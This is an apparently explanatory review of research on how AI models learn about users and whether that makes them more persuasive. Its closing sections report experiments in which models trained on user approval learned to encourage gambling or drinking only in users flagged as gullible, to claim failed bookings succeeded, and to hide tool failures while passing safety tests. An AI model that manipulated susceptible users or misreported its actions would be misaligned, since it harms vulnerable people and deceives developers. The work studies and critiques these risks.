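Knowing someone's age or job is useful to a persuader only insofar as it helps predict how susceptible that person is to a particular argument. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, tried to predict this susceptibility from people's past writing. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the comments that changed their mind. The task was to predict whether a comment would earn that mark, given the comment, the original post and the poster's Reddit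 history.

The average history contained 784 posts and comments, too many to use in full. The system therefore worked in steps:

1. A small language model read the new post and wrote a search query about something the post did not reveal. For a post on health policy, it might ask whether the person puts individual freedom above collective benefit.
2. A search program found the old posts and comments that best matched the query.
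3. Another small model summarized them in a short profile.
4. A third model received the post, the comment and the profile, and predicted whether the comment would succeed.

Because nobody had labeled profiles as good or bad, the researchers counted a profile as good if it led to correct predictions, and they trained the profile writer to produce such profiles. They trained the query writer in a similar way.

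Besides F1, Park and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

| Predicting model | F1 without profile | F1 with profile | AUC without profile | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
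| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The abstract highlights the rise in F1 from 33% to 47% for the larger Llama model. But out of 100 pairs of a successful and an unsuccessful comment, that model ranked 65 correctly without the profile and 68 with it. F1 also depends on how readily a model predicts success, and the profile may have changed that more than the model's ability to tell successful comments from unsuccessful ones. For GPT-4o mini, ranking accuracy (AUC) fell slightly with the profile. Most of the models' predictive ability came from the post and the comment, not from the person's history.

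People on this forum have asked others to change their minds, so they may differ from users who only want help with an email. The mark also records only whether someone changed their mind, not by how much. But a poor predictor can still help someone choose among many drafts, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* showed this with its reward model. A persuader could also learn more by testing an argument and watching the response than by reading old posts.

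### The argument from a widening gap in understanding

An assistant's developer can learn from millions of people how different kinds of users think and react. The assistant also stores what each user has told it. Users see only their own conversations and very little of how the system produces its replies. With each month of use, the system may therefore learn more about the user than the user learns about it. If such knowledge makes persuasion easier, users would become easier to influence the longer they used an assistant.

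Learning from many users helps a system make inferences about new ones. Cögendez and colleagues' classifier used patterns from some people's chats to estimate the personality of others. But such patterns are averages, which work best for typical people. More data from other programmers may make a system more confident that a woman who writes software is a man. Her own messages could correct the mistake, but in Zaman and Garimella's study, complete histories often didn't correct such mistakes.

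Memory adds to a system's knowledge only if users keep revealing new things. Karnam et al. (2026) analyzed about 825,000 ChatGPT interactions from 300 users and found that personal disclosures became more common and more varied over time. Zaman and Garimella found that disclosures were spread almost evenly, with 52% in the first half of the average history. In both studies, users kept revealing new information. This information becomes less valuable for simple attributes, because a system that already knows a user's country gains nothing from a second clue about it. But current worries, relationships and plans keep changing, and a system can keep up with them if it has access to recent conversations. The gap between what the system and the user know can also widen while the system's learning slows, as long as the user learns even more slowly.

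A user's profile can grow longer without becoming more accurate. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model extract lasting attributes of users from real and artificial conversations and asked people to check them. The share of doubtful or wrong attributes was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations than for the artificial ones. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had generalized too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16%, it had confused the task with the person, for example by taking the work experience in a fictional cover letter for the user's own.

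Other checks found fewer errors. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of ChatGPT's notes to be directly grounded in what the user had written. For *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), one of the researchers compared 50 profiles of Wikipedia contributors with the user pages they were based on and found relevant, supported information in every profile. Those pages often exist to describe the contributor, which makes the task easier. A note grounded in a conversation can still go beyond what the user said. In an example from InternetUA, a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user loved Nirvana.

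Errors limit what a persuader can do with a profile, but developers can reduce them. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to flag unsupported attributes, then sent the flagged ones back for revision. In a test with 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. The checkers in the main study agreed with each other only moderately, so "accepted" is a loose standard. Still, errors in today's profiles are a weak reason to expect the gap to stay small.

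Users can also learn more about the system. They can read and delete ChatGPT's notes about them or turn the memory off. European law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which is how Dash and colleagues obtained their data. They also built a tool that warns users when a message could lead to a sensitive note and suggests a different wording. In their tests, over 94% of the reworded messages no longer linked the information to the user. But the tool works on one message at a time, and a model can infer a user's gender or country from a history of messages that are each harmless.

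Experience can also make users warier, as it did in Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, where participants sometimes recognized bad advice. But a user who asks for an opinion on a career move rarely finds out whether the advice was slanted.

Users who can read an accurate list of the assistant's notes about them still can't see how it uses those notes. Someone who reads "nurse, has a teenage daughter, worries about letting people down" cannot tell whether the assistant appealed to guilt because of that worry. TalkTuner helps more because users can change an attribute and compare the replies, but it covers only four attributes, and fear of letting people down is not one of them.

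## Whether knowing the user makes AI more persuasive

A persuader who knows something about a person can choose arguments that suit that person. Researchers disagree about how much this helps AI persuade people. The most widely cited evidence comes from debates between GPT-4 and paid participants in the United States.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant spent ten minutes debating either GPT-4 or another participant and defended a randomly assigned side. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six details about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these details to make its arguments more convincing. Participants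 rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

The results are reported as odds, meaning the probability that a participant ends above a given level of agreement with the opponent, divided by the probability that they don't. The baseline is a human opponent who had no personal details about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds against the baseline | 95% interval |
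|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% therefore combines the effect of replacing the human with an AI and the effect of giving the AI personal details. So does the experiment's other well-known figure, that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, because it is the same result in another form: 1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. The 64.4% also leaves out ties. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be more persuasive in 39% of all comparisons and less persuasive in 21%.

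To find out what the personal details added, one has to compare GPT-4 with and without them:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

Personal details raised the odds by 48.7%, which the original article reported as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (September 2026) corrected the P-value to 0.07 in *Author Correction*, citing a calculation error. The confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personal details may have had no benefit or may have more than doubled the odds.

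Other researchers often misreport these figures. Dalmiere and colleagues cite the 81.2% as the gain from personalization over a persuader without personal data. This is literally true, because the human opponents had no such data, but most readers would assume the comparison was with the same AI without the data. Dalmiere and colleagues personalized the texts from every model in their own experiment, so it can't provide that comparison either. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, report the 64.4% as "roughly two-thirds of trials", which ignores the ties. An earlier version of the debate study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives 81.7% from 820 participants, also against human opponents.

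It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the details. Its vocabulary and style were almost the same with and without them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect it chose different points to raise. In the other conditions, participants tended to become more attached to the side they had to defend, so some of personalized GPT-4's advantage may come from avoiding this reaction.

### Political messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made the direct comparison with a much larger sample in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten details, including age, religion, occupation, location and party. GPT-4 then wrote 200-word messages, each on one of four issues, such as support for NATO. Some participants read a message tailored to between one and nine of their own details, some read one tailored to details that were wrong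 for them, and others read one written for people in general.

| Message | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| For people in general | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the reader's real details | 4.83 |
| Tailored to wrong details | 3.12 |

The general message did best, although its lead over the correctly tailored one could be due to chance. The reported P-value implies a 95% interval for the difference of about 3.6 percentage points in favor of the general message to 0.8 in favor of the tailored one, so a large gain from tailoring is unlikely under these conditions. Each additional detail raised the effect by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

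The messages with wrong details were significantly less persuasive than the general message, which helps explain the result, since it suggests that tailoring can weaken a message. GPT-4 may replace a strong, widely appealing argument with one that it associates with, say, older religious voters. Correct details may recover only part of that loss. On NATO, where the pattern was clearest, the effect was 0.96 points with wrong details, 5.62 with correct ones and 8.37 without any.

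Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may not depend on who is reading it. GPT-4 may be wrong about what people in a particular group believe. And its training may push it toward one typical view for each group, which would make tailored messages sound like stereotypes to everyone who doesn't hold that view.

Two psychologists, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, objected that the messages were barely personalized and that basic demographic details were too crude to personalize them well. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept the first point. Participants who read messages tailored to them were only 4.3 percentage points more likely to say that the message would appeal to someone fairly similar to themselves. On the second point, they reply that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns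 have these data but rarely know a voter's personality.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that political ads were more effective when they matched the reader's personality. Hackenburg and Margetts say that their own experiment, unlike this one, measured attitude change directly. Argyle and colleagues also measured attitudes and found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

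### Three kinds of personalization in conversation

A conversation gives a persuader more chances to use what it knows. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried personalization in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it in the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations in which about half included these reasons along with nine further details, such as age, ideology, trust in AI and how important the issue was to the participant.
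- They gave the same information to the reward model that chose among draft replies.

Across the three methods, personalization increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The effect without personalization was 8.5 points, so the relative gain was about 5%. On the study's trend line for model size, slightly less than a doubling of training computation would produce the same gain.

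This is the most precise estimate available, and poor data is unlikely to explain it, because a person's own explanation of why they hold a view seems more useful to a persuader than their age or income. But the comparison was also unusually demanding, because the model without this information could still learn about the participant from the conversation. If a participant said that rent control would protect their elderly mother, both versions of the model could respond to that. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing such things before the first message, not the total benefit of adapting to the person.

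### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalization on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. The AI wrote under three conditions:

- In the generic condition, it saw only the post it was answering.
- In the personalized condition, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's Reddit history.
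- In the third condition, the researchers used a model that they had fine-tuned on comments that had previously changed people's minds on the forum.

According to the researchers' unpublished draft, posters marked 18% of the personalized comments as having changed their minds, compared with 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the fine-tuned model. The rate for ordinary commenters was about 3%.

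The comparison between the personalized and generic conditions is more informative here than the sixfold advantage over humans that press coverage focused on. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters, who may also put far less effort into a typical comment. The one-point difference between the personalized and generic conditions could easily be due to chance, and it fits the small gain in the *Levers* conversations. However, nobody outside the team has been able to check the data through peer review, and errors in the inferred profiles could have hidden a larger benefit from personalization.

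The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. Nobody had consented to take part, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The AI had posed as people with invented histories, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The moderators also objected to the profiling, because people who had asked strangers for arguments had not agreed to have a model search their old posts for personal traits. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

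The researchers defended the work as important for understanding a real danger, and said a person had checked every comment before it was posted. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the university announced a stricter review process, and the researchers decided not to publish.

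The invented identities also make the results harder to interpret. If a comment succeeds because its writer claims to have survived the event under discussion, its success rate reflects a false credential as well as an argument. This most affects the comparison with honest human commenters, but it could also hide a benefit of personalization if a moving false story works on nearly everyone.

### Donation appeals and mismatched messages

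*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured what people gave as well as what they said. Participants in the United States saw six short social media posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Humans wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one that matched the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one that matched someone with different characteristics.

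In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalized posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, personalized posts raised more, receiving 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The difference between personalized and generic posts was about a quarter of a cent.

The gain in donations in the second experiment combines results for human and AI posts, but only the human posts had changed since the first experiment. In the first, students and graduates in behavioral science wrote for groups they might not belong to. In the second, the researchers recruited ordinary Americans to write for people like themselves and offered $10 prizes for the most successful posts, but they reused the GPT-4.5 posts from the first experiment. Readers rated the personalized AI posts as no more persuasive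 than the generic ones, with averages of 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale. The statistical test did not show that the gain in donations differed between human and AI posts, so the AI posts may have benefited too, but the experiment is not good evidence that they did.

Mistakes in tailoring had a clearer effect. Readers rated mismatched AI posts at 4.55, well below generic AI posts, while mismatched human posts scored about the same as generic human posts. Perhaps GPT-4.5 tailored its posts more obviously, which would make a mismatch easier to notice. An AI with many errors in its user model could then be less persuasive than an AI with no information about the user.

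*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing, found a similar effect. Participants read simulated scam messages that a language model had written for a particular recipient. They found a message more convincing when its details matched their role or current projects, and became suspicious when the details didn't fit. Personal details helped more often than they hurt. But a scam has to look like a real message from a colleague, and correct details help convince the recipient that it is. This may be one reason personal details add less to political persuasion, since people don't need proof of the sender's identity to be persuaded by an argument about rent control.

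### Adaptation to heart rate and pupil size

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot information that participants never knowingly shared. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the model received summaries of the sensor readings after every turn. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through the session.

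During the hidden phase, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensor readings and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole session, the readings were associated with an extra opinion shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07), or about 10% of the scale's range. Participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and in 12 of 46 without them.

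These are the largest effects in any of the experiments that compare an AI with and without information about the person, but the information may not have caused them. When the chatbot received sensor data, it also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt. In the comparison condition, it received neither. The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had sensor data, with about 68% of its replies containing one, compared with 92% when it did not. A more assertive chatbot might have been more persuasive even without the data.

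A preliminary test partly addresses this concern. Four judges compared replies that the model had written with the data, the instructions, both or neither. They recognized adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of cases with both, 15.1% with the instructions alone and 2.8% with the data alone. The instructions therefore had little visible effect without the data. But the judges rated how emotionally adapted the replies looked, not how persuasive they were. A better control would give the model the same instructions with another person's readings. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because there were only 24 participants.

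### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement between studies disappears when they make the same comparison. An AI with a profile of the user can be more persuasive than a human without one even if the profile adds nothing. Meguellati and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing AI and human ads written for the same personality traits, and found participants' preferences almost evenly split, at 51.1% to 48.9%. This shows that AI could personalize ads about as well as human writers, but not whether personalizing made the ads more persuasive. The large experiments that compared the same AI with and without profiles found gains of zero to one percentage point.

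The size of the gain also depends on how differently people respond to the same argument. Suppose a persuader has two arguments, each of which suits half of the audience. An argument moves the people it suits by *a* points and everyone else by *b* points. A persuader who picks the better argument with probability *p* gains

(*p* − ½) × (*a* − *b*)

over one who uses the same argument for everybody. If *a* is 9, *b* is 7 and the persuader picks correctly 60% of the time, the gain is 0.2 points. Even perfect knowledge would add only 1 point. If *a* is 13 and *b* is 3, the average is still 8, but the same 60% accuracy adds 1 point and perfect knowledge adds 5.

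Research on political messages suggests that small differences in response are more common. Hackenburg and Margetts cite evidence that such messages usually move people with different demographic traits in broadly similar ways. Better profiles would raise *p*, but they can't create differences in response. Differences may be larger on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, where an argument about security might persuade one user and put off another. None of the main experiments tested this kind of decision.

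A strong generic argument further reduces the gain from personalization. In the example with small differences, a third argument that moved everyone by 9 points would leave nothing for personalization to add. A chatbot that makes 20 claims in a conversation also doesn't have to choose between the two arguments, because it can use both and let the user respond to whichever one they find convincing. Personalization should therefore matter most when messages have to be short, as in an advertisement or a notification.

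All these experiments lasted one session. With a year of contact, a persuader could learn which kinds of argument had changed a particular user's mind and could wait until the user was undecided, which it would have little opportunity to do in a ten-minute conversation.

### Planning around another person's beliefs

Information about a person helps a model persuade them only if the model can work out how to use it. Psychologists call the ability to reason about what others know and want "theory of mind". Most tests of it in language models use questions about characters in a story. In MindGames, a task that Jared Moore and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model must instead use this reasoning to change someone's choice.

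The persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, for example the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust. The target knows only some of these nine effects. The persuader can reveal more of them but has to choose carefully. Revealing that a rival proposal speeds up development helps the persuader if the target dislikes fast development, but backfires if the target likes it. The persuader therefore needs to know what the target wants and already knows, and can ask the target if it doesn't.

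In the original experiment, people did significantly better than OpenAI's o1-preview when persuaders had to discover the target's preferences. When the researchers supplied the preferences, o1-preview did better than people. It could plan well with complete information about the target but was poor at gathering that information, often because it didn't ask. o1-preview dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

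Moore and colleagues continued this work in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). The target in their first experiment was a program that reasoned perfectly from its values and the facts it had. A persuader who revealed six of the nine facts at random would succeed about 7.5% of the time. Language models did very well when they could see the target's values and knowledge, but fell below this rate when they had to discover them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both situations.

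In the second experiment, people replaced the program as the target and played the role with values the researchers had assigned, such as liking safety and disliking speed. The ranking changed, with language models now beating human persuaders even when the target's values and knowledge were hidden. They also did so in a third experiment that measured changes in people's real beliefs.

A perfectly rational target changes its choice only when it receives the right facts, but people also respond to confident wording and a well-organized case. The models could therefore persuade people without first working out what they wanted, which fits how well generic arguments worked in the political experiments. Knowing the user could still make models more persuasive, because they did best against the rational target when they were given its values and knowledge. An assistant with an accurate memory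 of its user might have similar information without having to ask.

### A test of richer user models

An experiment could test whether knowing the user makes a model more persuasive by randomly assigning participants to three conditions. The same model would receive no history, several months of the participant's own conversations, or another person's conversations of the same length, with the same instructions to adapt to the user each time. If the model was more persuasive with the participant's own history than with the other person's, the gain would have to come from accurate knowledge, since the prompts would be equally long. If the gain then grew from one week of history to one month and from one month to six, this would be strong evidence that users become easier to influence as an assistant learns more about them.

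The experiment would have to be large. If ratings on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 18 points after adjustment for the first rating, detecting a 1-point gain four times out of five would take about 5,100 people per group. With 150 per group, the number of debates in each of Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4 conditions, a study could reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more. Small studies that find a significant effect are therefore likely to overestimate it.

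Participants would also need to return for several conversations so that the model could learn from earlier attempts, and the conversations would need to cover personal decisions as well as policies. So far, researchers have had to rely on simulations for some of this. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions over seven rounds and found that a profile of the user increased an AI's influence when the AI took a side. But language models also played all the people, and may respond to personalization much more predictably than humans do.

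None of the experiments described here gave an AI persuader months of a participant's real conversations with an assistant. The Zurich experiment came closest because it used people's posting histories, but it reduced those histories to a few demographic traits before passing them to the persuading model. Researchers could run a better test with people who consent to share their conversations. More than a thousand people gave Zaman and Garimella their ChatGPT histories for a study of what models can infer, and similar volunteers could be invited to join a persuasion experiment.

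## Training on user approval and the targeting of susceptible users

An assistant can come to influence its users even when its developer trains it only to please them, unlike the persuaders in the earlier experiments, which were instructed or trained to change people's minds. Many chat products let users mark a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training on these marks rewards whatever users like, including replies that mislead or harm them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model changes when user approval is its only reward.

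### Simulated users and their approval

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked with simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge, such as to gamble or drink | Encourage it and leave out the dangers |
| Booking | A request for a ticket or table, with a booking tool that always fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
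| Advice | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | Play down the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Language models also played the users. A model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes replies like the approved ones more probable and replies like the disapproved ones less probable. The updated model talked with new users, and the cycle repeated.

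At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. That assumption is plausible for booking, where no user can see that the tool has failed, but not for therapy, where many people would value honest advice. For the therapy setting, the researchers therefore mixed gameable users with ordinary ones who disliked harmful encouragement. The model received notes on each user's background, much like an assistant's stored memory. The notes on gameable users contained hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those on ordinary users contained hints that they were independent.

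### One model, two kinds of advice

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some replies in the advice setting. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the mixed population, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in gameable users and give everyone else appropriate advice, even when only 2% of users were gameable. Williams and colleagues give an example of two users who differ only in the character traits in their notes. The same model gives one user sound advice and encourages the other's harmful habit.

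The notes made it almost obvious which users were gullible, so the researchers tried subtler clues, this time with equal numbers of gameable and ordinary users. In one version, the groups differed only in their favorite color, and the model learned to treat users who liked red as gameable. It learned this faster than it had learned from notes about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, and the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary users.

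### Why targeting pays

An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose an honest reply earns an average rating of 6 from everyone. A harmful but flattering reply earns 9 from the 2% of users who are susceptible and 2 from all the others. The average rating then depends on who receives which reply:

- If everyone receives the honest reply, the average is 6.
- If everyone receives the flattering reply, it is 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14.
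- If only susceptible users receive the flattering reply, it is 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 6 = 6.06.

Flattering every user would greatly lower the average reward, so training would discourage it. Flattering only the 2% of users who are susceptible to it yields an average reward 0.06 points higher than being honest with everyone. The gain is tiny, but training reinforces whatever raises the reward.

In practice, a model will sometimes mistake an ordinary user for a susceptible one. Flattery gains 3 points with a susceptible user and loses 4 with an ordinary one, so it pays only if the probability *p* that the user is susceptible satisfies

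3*p* > 4(1 − *p*), or *p* > 57%

Only 2% of users are susceptible, so flattering a user increases the model's expected approval only when there is strong evidence that the user is one of them. The next table assumes 10,000 users and a model that recognizes 160 of the 200 susceptible ones.

| Share of ordinary users mistaken for susceptible | Ordinary users flattered by mistake | Total flattering replies | Change in total rating points |
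|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 196 | 356 | −304 |
| 1% | 98 | 258 | +88 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 170 | +440 |

With a 2% error rate, the model earns a higher average rating by being honest with everyone. At 1%, targeting susceptible users earns a slightly higher rating than honesty. At 0.1%, the gain is much larger, yet the model gives fewer harmful replies in total because it mistakes fewer ordinary users for susceptible ones. Just as many susceptible users receive harmful encouragement, but only 10 ordinary users see a reply that might make them complain. The average rating rises from 6 to about 6.04, which a developer would probably read as a small improvement. Better user modeling can therefore first make selective harm raise ratings and then make that harm harder to notice.

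The results with identical opening messages don't show that a model could pick out a 2% minority from subtle clues in conversation alone. If only 2% of users were susceptible, a model that wrongly flattered 20% of ordinary users would lose far more than it gained. Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the share of gameable users, but they obtained their 2% result with notes that gave strong hints.

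Their training method may also have given a small minority of users extra weight, because it used only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. If the researchers selected the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations from all users together, an enthusiastic 2% of users could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples.

Paid annotators, who rate replies for many AI developers, are harder to target than users. The model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. When users give the feedback themselves, the model has their messages and often stored notes about them.

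### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behavior into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Two measured sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and one measured toxic language. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained and original models' scores did not differ. A general test contains few of the clues that trigger the harmful behavior.

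The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a filter to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a detailed list of principles and one that turned rejected replies into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, one filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to raise doubts about whether the user should book at all. With both tactics, the model avoided mentioning the failed tool, but users are less likely to notice the second.

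Two problems seem to have limited the filter's effect. In the booking and advice settings, it often missed subtle steering, even though the researchers had instructed it to count hiding a booking error as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. A stronger filter than GPT-4o-mini might catch more of the subtle cases, but it would also have to catch the borderline ones.

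Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence about whether the model intends to manipulate.

### Simulated users and real ones

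The most serious objection is that the researchers created the susceptible users themselves, instructing one model to write gullible characters and another to reward the chatbot as such characters might. The therapy conversations also ended after a single reply, so they measured whether a simulated user approved of the advice, not whether anyone acted on it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic but argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would give this kind of feedback.

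Later data from real users make such feedback more plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Some conversations carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, meaning that they could distort a user's view of reality or lead the user to judge or act against their own values. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. But each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less risky reply.

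Comparisons between two replies to the same message suit this question better, and they show a weaker pattern. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed three public datasets in which people chose the reply they preferred. In the dataset with the strongest pattern, the preferred reply agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%. In the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

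When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, an open website where visitors compare models, but trailed by 2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture the values of people in five countries. These results undermine the idea that people generally reward flattery, but they are averages over many raters, so they can't rule out a small group that rewards it strongly.

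### Approval as one reward among several

Developers rarely use raw approval as the only reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta combined approval with scores for helpfulness and safety. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and used it to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the model in the simulations.

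In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on predicted reactions raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety than a version without this reward. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. With too much weight on reactions, models also learned to get Love reactions by adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues do not report that the model encouraged harmful habits or treated susceptible users differently, so the other rewards may have prevented the worst behavior seen in the simulations. But they publish overall results, which could hide a change that affected only a few users.

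Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart, and reactions clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Training on reactions therefore gives more weight to people who react often. If 2% of users reacted ten times as often as everyone else, they would supply 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.98), or about 17%, of all the hearts. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart when the chatbot turns them down. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead.

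On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

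The checks before release mostly looked good. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user data. The episode is strong evidence that user approval can mislead a developer even when the model is much larger and is also trained on several other rewards. It is not evidence of targeting, because the flattery was widespread enough for the company to recognize the problem within days. That might have taken much longer if only 2% of users had been affected.

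Replacing users with an AI judge may not solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of these instructions rewarded agreement, which the request had not mentioned. A small Llama model trained with them agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The researchers had selected values likely to increase such agreement. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

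### Stored context and agreement with the user

Targeting requires a model to answer differently depending on what it knows about the user. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether stored information about a user makes models agree more with that user, without further training on approval.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 commercial and open models messages from invented users that invited agreement with a doubtful claim. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the message. Placing a long conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the message reduced the increase to 2.4 points.

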